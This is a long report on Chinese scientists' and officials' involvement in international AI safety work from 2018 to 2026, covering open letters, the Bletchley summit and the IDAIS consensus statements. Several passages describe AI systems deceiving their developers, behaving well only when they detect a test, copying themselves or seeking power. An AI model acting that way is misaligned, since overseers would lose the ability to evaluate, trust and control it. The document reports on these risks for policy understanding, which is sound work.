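The US Justice Department launched the China Initiative in November 2018 to counter economic espionage. Prosecutors charged several academics with hiding links to Chinese institutions rather than stealing secrets, and some of the cases collapsed. The department ended the programme in February 2022 after complaints of bias, but by then it had frightened many scientists who were never under investigation. *Caught in the Crossfire* (2022), based on a survey of scientists of Chinese origin in the United States, who could have connected the two countries' research communities, found that a majority felt a chilling effect. Engineers and computer scientists were especially likely to consider avoiding federal grants, and junior faculty were among the most inclined to consider leaving the country.

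In October 2018 Baidu became the first Chinese company to join the Partnership on AI, a non-profit founded by large American technology firms to promote responsible AI. Baidu left in 2020, reportedly because of the cost of membership, so politics may not have been the reason. Its departure left the Partnership without a link to China's AI industry.

On 7 October 2019 the US Commerce Department announced that it was adding 28 Chinese organisations, including the AI companies SenseTime, Megvii and iFlytek, to the Entity List of foreign organisations to which US exports need a licence. It said it was listing them for their part in the repression of Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. A Megvii representative had helped write China's national AI principles four months earlier. The first CISS–Brookings round opened 16 days after the announcement.

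A listing restricts exports but does not forbid conversation, and Zhu co-led the dialogue even though his university had been on the list since 2015. Scientific contact suffered largely because institutions were cautious. After the Commerce Department listed the telecoms company Huawei in May 2019, the engineering association IEEE stopped Huawei employees from reviewing papers for its journals, then reversed the decision within days. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology ended a research partnership with iFlytek in 2020.

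The chip controls of 7 October 2022 targeted China's whole AI sector. American firms now needed a licence to sell China the most advanced AI chips or the equipment for making them, and US citizens needed one to support advanced chip production there. Washington argued that such chips would strengthen China's armed forces. Xiao wrote in her response to Sisson that Chinese people saw export controls and Entity List additions as attempts to contain China's AI development. She had said earlier that new sanctions made the dialogue harder to hold, but the eighth round still took place less than a year after the chip controls.

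### Joint research in AI

Publication counts show that scientific ties weakened, but AI held up better than most fields. *Changes in co-publication patterns* (2022) found that in most fields, US–China papers began to fall sharply as a share of world output in 2020. *A half-century of global collaboration in science and the 'Shrinking World'* (2022) dates the downturn to about 2019 and suggests that American measures against technology leakage could be responsible. The pandemic also began in 2020 and kept students and visiting scholars at home, so the timing alone doesn't show how much each cause contributed.

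Rapid growth in joint US–China AI papers seems to have stopped around 2021, but the number probably did not fall. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, initially counted 9,660 joint papers for 2021, five times as many as in 2010 and more than for any other pair of countries. Feng's *US-China collaboration in AI papers drops amid ongoing tech war* reported that this was down from more than 10,000 the year before. Tech Monitor called it the first decline since at least 2010 and named the China Initiative as the likely cause. But Stanford's 2023 report gave a rise of 2.1% for the same year, and ETO, a data project at Georgetown University, counted a rise of about 3%. The early figure may have been lower because databases take time to include recent papers.

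The longer trend is clearer. American researchers took part in over half of China's international collaborations in 74 critical technologies a decade ago and in a quarter now, according to an Australian think tank's study described in Kan and Meghjani's *US-China tension fuels decoupling in tech research, study shows*. The study covers far more than AI, and part of the change may reflect new Chinese partnerships with other countries. Chinese computer science has meanwhile grown less dependent on American partners. The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026) reports that authors based in China led 40% of the articles published in 2025 by the Association for Computing Machinery, a New York-based society, double the share in 2020.

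### New organisations in Beijing

Four of the organisations through which China later took part in AI safety were founded in these years. Tsinghua set up CISS in November 2018, the month the China Initiative began, and BAAI opened in Beijing the same month. I-AIIG, also at Tsinghua, and Concordia AI both started in 2020.

Xiao Qian held senior posts at both Tsinghua bodies, CISS and I-AIIG. In December 2020 CISS and Brookings presented their first results at the university's new international forum on AI governance. According to the South China Morning Post, Fu said there that experts considered the weaponisation of AI inevitable, and she called for an inclusive international committee to develop norms. Xue Lan worked on rules for civilian AI at I-AIIG, while Concordia AI concentrated on the safety of advanced AI when most Chinese security experts were still discussing weapons.

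## Open letters and summits: the turn to catastrophic risk from 2023

Before 2023, Chinese scientists who worried about very advanced AI mostly discussed it among themselves, in cautious terms. OpenAI, an American company, released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 and the more capable GPT-4 model the following March. Over the next eight months, Chinese scientists signed foreign open letters about the dangers of AI, and one of them raised the risk of human extinction at the UN Security Council. In November 2023, the Chinese government signed a declaration that AI could cause catastrophic harm.

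### The pause letter

In late March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology, published an open letter that called for developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter, whose signatories included Elon Musk, went well beyond the Chinese ethics documents of 2019.

Zeng Yi signed the letter, as MIRI notes. South China Morning Post's *Several Chinese AI experts back call by Musk and others* found other signatories in mainland China and Hong Kong, who had very different reasons for signing. One thought AI would outgrow people in a couple of years, and that they could not simply pray for a smarter machine to have compassion. Another wanted big companies to coordinate their work on large models, but did not agree with everything in the letter. Alfonso Ngan, an associate dean at the University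 of Hong Kong, talked mainly about giving universities time to adjust their coursework and exams.

Zeng and three colleagues then ran an anonymous online survey, which 566 people in China had answered by 4 April. They reported in *Voices from China on “Pause Giant AI Experiments”* (Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence, 2023) that 27% supported the proposed pause and another 6% wanted to pause all research on large models. About 31% opposed a pause and 30% thought it would not work. But 91% wanted mandatory ethics, safety and governance rules for every large model used in public-facing services, as did 83% of those who opposed the pause.

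The respondents were not a random sample, and 92% of them already knew about large models, so the results are weak evidence of what the Chinese public thinks. The 91% figure also does not measure fear of catastrophe, because the question covered ethics and governance in general, and 86% of respondents expected large models to be good for society. The survey does suggest that many Chinese AI researchers wanted binding rules without a halt to development.

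### One sentence about extinction

On 26 May Robin Li, the chief executive of Baidu, warned at a technology forum in Beijing against losing control of advanced AI. Concordia AI wrote in *AI Safety in China #1* that it knew of no earlier public reference to loss of control by the head of a major Chinese technology company. Most of Li's speech was about the benefits of large models. He wanted the countries with advanced AI to write rules together, and he gave a competitive reason for joining in, saying that only those who reach "the cards table" get a say.

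Four days later the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. TechNode's *Leading experts warn of AI extinction risk backed by three Chinese researchers* (2023) reported more than 370 signatories at the launch. The three Chinese signatories were Zhang Ya-Qin and Zhan Xianyuan of Tsinghua University and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

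The organisers' longer list, on the Center for AI Safety's page for the *Statement on AI Risk*, also includes academics at Wuhan University and the Beijing Electronic Science and Technology Institute, researchers at the technology companies SenseTime and ByteDance, and Brian Tse, head of Concordia AI. The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed. The three Chinese experts at the launch were academics, and Li was not among them.

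The signatories of the Center for AI Safety's May 2023 statement named human extinction as a risk, which the committee behind China's 2021 ethical norms had not done. They did not say how AI might cause extinction, how likely it was or what anyone should do, so people with very different views of the danger could sign. The Center kept the text short to make it easier for experts to voice their concern and see how many others shared it.

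### A safety forum in Beijing

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) opened its annual conference on 9 June. People in the field call this large event the "AI Spring Festival Gala", after China's most-watched television show. According to China Policy's *Beijing Academy of AI annual conference*, a deputy mayor of Beijing and Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology, spoke at the opening, and more than 200 scholars and practitioners took part, some online. The line-up in Synced (2023) includes OpenAI head Sam Altman and four Turing Award winners. The winners included Geoffrey Hinton, who had recently begun warning about AI, and Yann LeCun, a well-known critic of such warnings.

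Concordia AI co-hosted and moderated a full day on AI safety and alignment on 10 June. Speakers came from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, as well as BAAI, Tsinghua and Peking University. Hinton explained why he now expected superintelligence sooner than he once had, and why people might struggle to control it. Huang Tiejun, BAAI's dean, shared this concern about controlling something more intelligent than its makers. He thought researchers knew too little about building safe AI to close the discussion.

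Andrew Yao held a public conversation with Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who has warned for years about losing control of AI. They discussed how countries could come to cooperate before they began an arms race over artificial general intelligence. According to Wallstreetcn's *Turing Award winner Yao Qizhi talks with Stuart Russell* (2023), Russell's main worry at the time was the apparently unrestrained competition among technology companies.

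Altman asked Chinese researchers to contribute to alignment, arguing in a speech that the problem was hard enough to need "the best minds from around the world" (BNN Bloomberg, 2023). He had a commercial interest in appearing cooperative, and his hosts were building large models themselves. Still, a state-backed laboratory had devoted a day of its main public event to the control of future AI, a subject that took up one clause of the Beijing principles of 2019. The conference also brought together several people who would found the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) that autumn.

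### Zeng Yi at the Security Council

The UN Security Council held its first debate on AI in New York on 18 July 2023, with Britain in the chair. According to the official record, *Maintenance of international peace and security* (UN Security Council, 2023), two outside experts briefed the members, Zeng Yi and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. Zeng began by saying that he was giving his personal view.

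Zeng called generative AI an information-processing tool without real understanding, and objected to chatbots using the word "I". But he told the Council that both near-term and long-term AI carried a risk of human extinction. In the near term, he said, people had found no way to protect themselves from AI that exploited human weaknesses, and such a system would not know what death meant. In the long term, "we have not given super-intelligence any practical reasons why it ...", and he said a solution might take decades.

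His near-term argument is unusual, because most warnings about extinction concern machines more capable than people. He did not describe how a system without understanding could kill everyone, so this part of his case remained thin. He was more specific about what governments should do:

- set up a Security Council working group on AI, covering near-term and long-term challenges;
- keep all AI-enabled weapons under effective human control, without overloading the people in charge;
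- leave the final decision on using nuclear weapons to humans;
- keep AI out of diplomatic negotiations, where it could amplify deception and distrust.

Zeng made the nuclear point in public nine months before the American leaders of the CISS–Brookings dialogue listed it among their shared understandings. UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged the same principle at the meeting where Zeng spoke, so it was not unique to Zeng or the dialogue.

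China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, spoke separately. He named privacy, false information, inequality and jobs as growing concerns, and singled out misuse by terrorists as a significant threat to peace. He did not mention extinction, but he wanted to stop AI from running away "like a wild horse" and to ensure that "humankind has the ability to press the pause button at critical moments". He also accused unnamed developed countries of obstructing other countries' technology to keep their own dominance, and wanted each country to govern AI in its own way.

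Zeng and the ambassador both supported human control, but for different reasons, and only the ambassador spoke for the state. China's domestic rules were even further from Zeng's concerns. Five days earlier, Chinese regulators had published interim measures on generative AI, and Concordia AI found that these did not address extreme risks such as loss of control.

### From warning to proposals

In October 2023, a group of 24 researchers published "Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress", which explained how a catastrophe might happen and what governments should do to prevent it. The journal *Science* published it in May 2024 as "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress", with Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian Turing Award winner, as first author. In *AI Safety in China #4*, Concordia AI identified four Chinese co-authors: Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and Xue Lan of Tsinghua, and Gao Qiqi of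 the East China University of Political Science and Law.

The co-authors argued that future autonomous systems could adopt harmful goals, deceive people and gain influence in society until humans permanently lost control of them. They thought this could lead to large-scale loss of life and even extinction. They recommended that large technology companies and public funders spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethics. They also said governments should require developers to register frontier models and should evaluate them for dangerous capabilities.

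Xue and Gao both sat on the science ministry's expert committee, whose 2019 principles had none of this detail. Co-authoring a long paper also commits a person to more than signing a one-sentence statement does, though 24 people rarely agree on every line.

Registration was already familiar in China, though not as a safeguard against frontier risks. In August 2023, scholars led by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state think tank, had published a model AI law with stricter terms than registration. It would require developers of the riskiest systems to get a government permit and show that they could prevent loss of control. The draft was unofficial, but the scholars hoped to influence a law that the State Council had put on its work plan that June.

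### The Bletchley summit

Since the summer, Rishi Sunak's British government had been planning the first global summit on AI safety, and it chose to focus on major risks from the most capable models. In July, it had explained to the UN Security Council why it was inviting a wide range of countries: AI would affect every country, so the response had to involve "the widest coalition of international actors". Sunak applied this reasoning to China in a speech a week before the summit, arguing that no AI strategy could be serious without at least trying to engage all the leading AI powers.

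Singer and colleagues write that the invitation caused significant controversy. Some of the strongest objections came from Sunak's own Conservative Party. Liz Truss, his predecessor as prime minister, asked him to withdraw the invitation because she thought Beijing saw AI as a means of state control and a tool of national security. Passages on military command and social stability in China's 2017 plan gave her view some support. But her doubts about trusting Beijing did not address Sunak's argument, which was about whose systems could cause harm. A safety agreement that left out a leading developer would not cover its models.

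The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. China sent Wu Zhaohui, the vice minister who had opened the BAAI conference in June, and he spoke at the opening plenary. Wu called for better management of technological risks, continued human control over AI and a stronger voice for developing countries. He cited the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi Jinping had announced two weeks earlier, and offered more dialogue on AI safety "with all sides".

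Brian Tse of Concordia AI and representatives of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Alibaba and Tencent also attended. Several of the Chinese academics had just signed a statement from the first IDAIS meeting that AI might threaten human existence within decades. They had gone much further than their own government, whose vice minister had spoken of control without mentioning existential risk.

Twenty-eight countries, including China and the United States, signed the Bletchley Declaration together with the European Union. They recognised the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most significant capabilities of frontier models. They also resolved to support an international network of research on frontier AI safety and to keep a global dialogue going. The declaration does not mention extinction or impose binding duties.

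The Bletchley Declaration mattered for China because the government itself signed it, accepting in writing that AI could cause catastrophic harm, whether by accident or by design. A research institute and an advisory committee had written the earlier Chinese texts on long-term risk. Sunak said he was pleased that China had signed the same text as everyone else, and called it "a good start".

China had joined the other governments in a shared assessment of the risks. On the second day, a smaller group of governments that did not include China agreed with leading AI companies on a practical next step, testing new models for safety.

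### After Bletchley

Senior Chinese officials spoke of severe risks from AI more often in the following months. Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) reports that Premier Li Qiang, asked about AI at Davos in January 2024, discussed red lines that AI must not cross, to avoid existential risks. Soon afterwards, Foreign Minister Wang Yi listed human control and risk assessment among China's aims for AI. In March 2024, China joined more than 120 countries in co-sponsoring the UN General Assembly's first resolution on AI, which the United States had initiated. Concordia AI saw growing convergence among the major powers. But much of the resolution dealt with development and unequal access to technology, so countries could support it without worrying about loss of control.

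At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, Concordia AI's Brian Tse called for international agreement on red lines, testing and countermeasures for the most serious AI risks. In Paris in February 2025, Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) at an official side event. A workshop at the New Delhi summit in February 2026 covered the red lines campaign, which several Chinese institutions had joined in September 2025.

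### The calls of 2025

That campaign, the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, began at the UN General Assembly in September 2025. The French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society manage it. Signatories urge governments to agree by the end of 2026 on what AI must never do or be used to do, and to enforce the agreement. The organisers give examples, such as AI copying itself without human permission or controlling the launch of nuclear weapons, but do not ask signatories to endorse any particular line. They report six workshops in five countries and contact with diplomats from more than 20 countries in the first six months, but do not mention any negotiations between governments.

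More than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations have signed. The signatories include Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and Xue Lan of Tsinghua, and Zeng, who signed as dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI). At least four mainland organisations signed in their own names: BAAI, Beijing-AISI, the Shanghai AI Research Institute and Z.ai, the name Zhipu AI now uses abroad. The open letters of 2023, by contrast, mainly collected individual names. BAAI and Z.ai both build large models, so any red lines that governments agreed on would apply to them.

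The Future of Life Institute published a more radical statement on 22 October 2025. Its signatories want a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" (quoted in Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). The institute soon counted almost 65,000 signatures. Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures* names Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin among the signatories. The institute also lists a Peng Zhang among the AI company executives who signed. Z.ai's chief executive has the same name.

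The table gives the known Chinese signatories of each text. Most of the counts are minimums.

| Text | Chinese signatories, by institution | What they supported |
|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Chinese Academy of Sciences 1; several start-up founders and Hong Kong academics | A six-month halt to training above GPT-4's level |
| Statement on AI Risk, May 2023 | Tsinghua 2; Chinese Academy of Sciences, Wuhan University, Beijing Electronic Science and Technology Institute, SenseTime, ByteDance and Concordia AI 1 each | Treating extinction risk as a global priority |
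| "Managing AI Risks", October 2023 | Tsinghua 3; East China University of Political Science and Law 1 | Registration, evaluations and a third of research budgets for safety and ethics |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | The Chinese government | Recognition of catastrophic harm; joint research and dialogue |
| Call for red lines, September 2025 | Tsinghua 3; Beijing-AISI 1; four organisations | An enforceable international agreement by the end of 2026 |
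| Statement on superintelligence, October 2025 | Tsinghua 2 | A conditional ban |

### How much a signature is worth

The same few people supported many of these texts. Zhang Ya-Qin supported four of the five written by experts, Yao and Zeng three each, and Xue two. These four people account for nine of the ten documented university and institute signatures on the 2023 paper and the two 2025 calls. This is good evidence that a few senior scientists hold their views firmly, but much weaker evidence that concern has spread through Chinese AI research, where thousands of people could have signed and did not.

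In 2023 the Chinese signatories mostly supported a general warning, but in 2025 Yao and Zhang supported a ban. Yao was not among the Chinese signatories when the extinction statement was launched, but this may have had nothing to do with its content, since people also don't sign such letters because nobody asked them or because they dislike the other signatories. Zeng's view has been steady. At a public panel with the American senator Bernie Sanders in April 2026, he argued that nobody had a practical way to make superintelligence safe enough, much as he had told the Security Council in 2023.

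It is harder to judge how far the authorities approved. As with Track 2 meetings, repeated signatures by professors at state universities suggest that the party tolerates the subject. But the government gives up little by tolerating it, since an open letter does not restrict any Chinese laboratory. The ban that Yao and Zhang supported in 2025 also conflicts with official policy. Local governments in China's three main AI centres had already published plans on artificial general intelligence or large models, mainly to speed up development. The two men's signatures show that Chinese scientists had some room to depart from that policy abroad.

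The most important organisations missing from the red lines call are companies. Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance, DeepSeek and Tencent did not sign, which leaves Z.ai as the only major Chinese AI company that did. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not sign either, although employees of all three signed as individuals. In both China and the United States, people who work on frontier AI have been more willing to accept limits than the firms that would have to follow them. CnAISDA is also missing, even though Yao, Xue and Zeng all have leading roles in it. It represents China abroad, so it presumably has less freedom than its members do.

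## The International Dialogues on AI Safety, 2023 to 2026

In October 2023, a group of Chinese and foreign scientists began meeting to write their own statements on AI safety, whereas people who sign an open letter approve someone else's text. By the end of April 2026, the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) had held five meetings, and the participants had published a joint statement from each. These statements are better evidence than the open letters of what senior Chinese scientists will accept, because they contain detailed requests, several of which would burden China's own AI developers.

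### How a meeting works

Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell convened the first meeting. Russell's research group at Berkeley, the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), ran it with the non-profit FAR.AI and the Ditchley Foundation, a British body that hosts private conversations. Two of the organisers, Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk, then founded the Safe AI Forum to run the later meetings. According to FAR.AI's *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*, the forum was one of its projects until the second half of 2024 and then became independent. The forum takes no money from AI companies.

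Heide had studied this kind of meeting. *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023) drew on research about Track 2 diplomacy to advise organisers, and discussed the risks and benefits of such events.

The Safe AI Forum works with a local partner for each meeting. In Beijing it worked with the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), and in Shanghai with Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, which Yao heads. The Berggruen Institute, a funder of the CISS–Brookings dialogue, provided its house in Venice, and an AI governance programme at Oxford University co-hosted the London meeting.

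The organisers choose whom to invite, and the first four statements each have between 19 and 32 signatories. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (FAR.AI, 2024) describes the Beijing meeting of 10 and 11 March 2024, which followed the usual order. On the first day the participants compared research plans and possible regulations in private, then agreed a statement. On the second day they presented it to senior Chinese officials and chief executives, including Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the start-up 01.AI. The Venice group presented its statement to policymakers and other experts, including Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, who also signed it. The Shanghai group presented its statement to Chinese officials and technology executives. The meetings are therefore mostly Track 2, with a final session closer to Track 1.5.

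The organisers publish the statement in English and Chinese, with the signatories' names, but keep the discussion private. The organisers wrote that Chinese officials in Beijing, whom they did not name, "expressed enthusiasm" about the statement, which could mean anything from politeness to real interest.

Signing a dialogue's statement does not prove that someone attended in person. FAR.AI listed Geoffrey Hinton among the attendees of the 2024 Beijing meeting, but Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) describes his trip to Shanghai in July 2025 as apparently his first visit to China. Gu (2025) reported in *“AI教父”辛顿, 姚期智等科学家*, for the Chinese news site Huanqiu, that Bengio took part in the Shanghai meeting remotely.

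### Ditchley Park, October 2023

The first group met at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, and released its statement on 31 October, the day before the Bletchley summit opened. CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) gives the full text. The statement's central claim is that coordinated global action on research and governance is critical to keeping uncontrolled frontier AI from posing unacceptable risks to humanity.

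The signatories wanted governments to require registration of models above a certain capability, including open-source copies, and to monitor large data centres, track AI incidents and make frontier developers submit to independent audits. If a system crossed a red line, its operators would have to shut down the system and all its copies at once. The signatories also wanted leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety, a figure that Yao, Zhang and Bengio also supported that month in "Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress".

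The Ditchley group did not say where the red lines should be. Its shutdown rule also has a gap, because nobody can recall an open-weight model once others have downloaded it. The group that met in London in 2026 acknowledged this when it called such releases "irreversible".

The conveners' remarks in the press release differed in tone. Russell said that developers who could not show their systems were safe "cannot build or deploy their systems. Full stop." Yao spoke of working together as a global community, and Zhang of investing heavily in safety research. All of them had signed the same demands, but the two Chinese conveners left talk of prohibition to their foreign colleagues, at least in the remarks the organisers chose to publish.

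### Beijing, March 2024

Five months later the second group filled in the missing red lines. Under IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), no AI system should:

- have the ability to replicate or upgrade itself unless people expressly agree and take part;
- act to increase its power and influence unduly;
- substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the treaties on biological and chemical weapons;
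- be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or similar harm;
- be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about whether it might cross one of the other lines.

Some of these lines are easier to enforce than others. Developers can test a model for an ability such as self-copying before release, though the model might never use it. The line on power-seeking concerns what a model does, and someone has to decide how much influence counts as "unduly" increased. Zeng Yi, one of the signatories, described the underlying fear more bluntly in an interview that month, quoted by MIRI, saying that a superintelligence "will see humans as humans see ants".

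Under the most demanding proposal, countries would have to adopt regulations that met a global standard, and those that failed an international audit would lose access to global markets. Under China's 2019 national AI principles, dialogue had to respect each country's own practices, and such an audit would let foreigners judge Chinese law. Xue Lan, who chaired the committee that wrote those principles, signed the Beijing statement anyway. The US government would probably have disliked the audit just as much.

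### Venice, September 2024

Participants in the third dialogue, held from 5 to 8 September 2024, turned to what governments should do if prevention failed. Their main claim was that AI safety is a global public good, meaning that it benefits every country, whether or not that country helped to pay for it. Because each country is tempted to leave the cost to others, the signatories wanted states to cooperate on safety research and keep it separate from their competition over AI capabilities.

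The phrase "public good" had already appeared at Ditchley, where the Chinese text translated it loosely as "common interest" (共同利益). In Venice, the Chinese version used the economists' term (公共产品). The Venice statement, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), makes three proposals based on the concept.

The first was emergency preparedness. Each state would set up an authority able to detect and respond to AI incidents, and these authorities would jointly write a global contingency plan. An international body would bring the authorities together and ensure that states adopted a minimum set of measures: model registration, disclosure and "tripwires" (agreed signs of danger that trigger a response).

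Under the second proposal, a safety assurance framework, experts would set early-warning thresholds, levels of capability at which a model might be getting close to a red line. Models below the thresholds would need only limited testing. Developers of models above them would have to submit a safety case, a quantitative analysis strong enough to convince the scientific community that the design was safe. States could require independent experts to approve the safety case before further training or release, and monitoring would continue while the model was in use.

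The last proposal was for research into verification, meaning ways for a state to check what developers or other states say about their AI. The Venice group suggested outside audits, software records and mechanisms built into AI chips, and wanted governments and philanthropists to pay for developing them. Participants in the CISS–Brookings talks on military AI had also faced the problem of verification.

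Two versions of the text are in circulation. In the one above, the research funds would grow to "a significant fraction" of world spending on AI research. Gardels's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, in the Berggruen Institute's magazine, includes a version that sets the target at a third, as at Ditchley. It is unclear from the two texts which figure came first or who changed it.

A Futurism article criticised the signatories for being vague about what the risks were and how they might come about. This is fair if the Venice text is read on its own, but that text refers readers to the Beijing red lines. The article also pointed out that the signatories had not said whether the new international bodies would be inside the United Nations, which matters for China because it prefers to work through the UN system.

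### Shanghai, July 2025

The fourth meeting ran in Shanghai from 22 to 25 July 2025 and ended the day before the World AI Conference (WAIC) opened there. Earlier statements had mostly described loss of control as a future danger. The Shanghai signatories wrote that some existing systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity" to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts, and gave several examples of deception by AI systems. Concordia AI, whose head Brian Tse signed, thought most of the statement repeated earlier ones and that its claim about existing systems was the important change.

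Deception matters because the earlier proposals depend on testing. If a model behaves well only when it detects a test, the results reveal little about what it will do afterwards, and a safety case built on them is weaker. The signatories responded with three requests, which FAR.AI summarised in *International Dialogues on AI Safety*. They asked governments to require safety evaluations and monitoring before and after release. They also asked the international community to agree on red lines that outsiders can verify, with a body to coordinate standards, and researchers to develop systems that are safe by design rather than through later additions.

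Gu reported that this was the first call on governments and researchers to ensure that advanced AI is aligned with human intentions and under human control, but the Ditchley group had asked for both in 2023. Still, Gu told a wide Chinese audience, on a website linked to the party press, that AI had deceived its developers and might escape human control.

After the talks, the scientists took the statement to officials and executives. During the same visit, Hinton met Chen Jining, the party secretary of Shanghai and a member of the Politburo, and Long Teng, a vice minister of science and technology. The official summaries mention safety only in general terms. Concordia AI thought it likely that Hinton raised loss of control, because he talked about it publicly all week.

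### London, April 2026

The fifth group met at the Royal Society from 17 to 19 April 2026 and took up a more immediate subject, AI-driven attacks that could cause widespread harm to society. Tsinghua AIR, the institute that Zhang founded, reproduces the group's statement in both languages in *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). The signatories wrote that frontier systems could do in hours coding work that takes expert teams weeks, and could find and exploit weaknesses in every major operating system and browser. They predicted that within a year non-state actors with minimal capacity would gain some cyberattack capabilities that only states had possessed, and they expected some damage whatever governments did.

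The signatories asked governments to protect critical infrastructure urgently and to learn to test models for cyberattack capabilities. Models above an agreed threshold would need testing before release, and developers might have to delay releasing them. The signatories wanted these requirements in a legal compact because they did not think voluntary commitments were enough. Trusted defenders would get early access to the models so that they could repair weaknesses first, and developers would verify the identity of people using the most dangerous models.

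Biological misuse was the second subject. The signatories said that in two years frontier systems had gone from well below PhD-level experts to above them at answering open-ended questions, writing laboratory protocols and finding faults in experiments. They recommended mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and similar material, and tiered oversight like laboratory biosafety levels. For open-weight models, they suggested removing the most dangerous biological knowledge from the training data. They admitted that this would not be a lasting solution on its own, but thought it could gain time.

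The choice of subject made cooperation easier to propose, because criminals and terrorists threaten both the United States and China, and neither government has to trust the other's intentions to benefit from stopping them. The signatories named the two countries as having a particular responsibility for coordination, whereas the Ditchley group had mentioned only "leading AI nations". They left out hacking by states, which Washington and Beijing regularly accuse each other of. Loss of control, the main subject in Shanghai nine months earlier, appears only briefly near the end of the statement, as a future risk.

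The approach had changed too. In 2024 the Beijing group had said that no AI system should be *able* to carry out seriously harmful cyberattacks on its own, or substantially help people to design weapons of mass destruction. The London group's account implies that frontier systems had come close to both limits or crossed them, though the signatories did not say so or use the term "red line". In most of their requests, they assumed that dangerous capabilities would exist and tried to control who could use them.

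The stakes are "trillions of dollars and millions of lives" in the English text, but hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives in the official Chinese translation. The discrepancy looks like a mistake, but it is awkward because the document was meant to give two governments a common understanding of a threat.

### Counting the Chinese signatories

The organisers' lists show who joined and when. The count below covers people based at institutions in mainland China, whatever their nationality. Researchers at the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute count as university scholars because they also teach at Tsinghua. Tang Jie, who is at both Tsinghua and Zhipu AI, counts under Zhipu AI.

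| Meeting | All signatories | At mainland institutions | Universities and Chinese Academy of Sciences | State-backed laboratories | Ministry institutes | Companies | Independent organisations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, 2023 | 19 | 4 (21%) | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Beijing, 2024 | 24 | 13 (54%) | 6 | 3 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Venice, 2024 | 32 | 12 (38%) | 7 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Shanghai, 2025 | 32 | 15 (47%) | 8 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

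The Venice figures include Zhang Ya-Qin, whom FAR.AI records as a signatory. Another version of the list omits him, which would make the count 11 of 31. For London, Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) names Yao and Zhang as signatories, so there were at least two Chinese signatories.

Company staff first signed in Beijing, including Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Zhipu AI, and Li Hang, the head of research at ByteDance. Two researchers from Shanghai AI Laboratory first signed in Venice. The first signatories from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) were the head of its AI institute and a colleague, who signed in Shanghai. CAICT belongs to the industry ministry, so these two were closer to the government than any earlier Chinese signatory still in post. They also endorsed a stronger claim than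 those in the earlier statements, that deception by AI was already happening.

Location explains part of the pattern. People at mainland institutions gave half of the signatures at the two meetings in China (28 of 56), but only 16 of 51 at Ditchley and Venice. Local hosts also brought their own people. BAAI, for example, had three signatories when it co-hosted in Beijing and none in Shanghai. The fall from four company signatories to two may therefore reflect travel and invitations more than any change in Chinese firms' views.

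The four statements have 44 Chinese signatures from 25 people. Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin signed all four, and Xue Lan, Fu Ying, Zeng Yi and Zhang Hongjiang, BAAI's founding chairman, signed three each. These six account for 20 of the 44 signatures. But the group did widen. Eight of the 15 Chinese signatories in Shanghai were new to the series, and they came from Fudan University, CAICT, Concordia AI and the start-up StepFun as well as from Tsinghua and Shanghai AI Laboratory. This widening is less clear in the open letters, where a handful of names recur.

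### What the statements changed

Several of the scientists' proposals resemble passages in later official texts. In July 2025, WAIC released a Global AI Governance Action Plan that supports risk assessments, emergency response, sharing information about threats, and safety tests that countries would mutually recognise. Ten months earlier, the Venice group had asked for something like each of these measures. The *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026) endorses "risk warning and emergency response systems" and permanent human control. It also mentions the potential threat that frontier AI poses to critical infrastructure, which was the London group's first concern.

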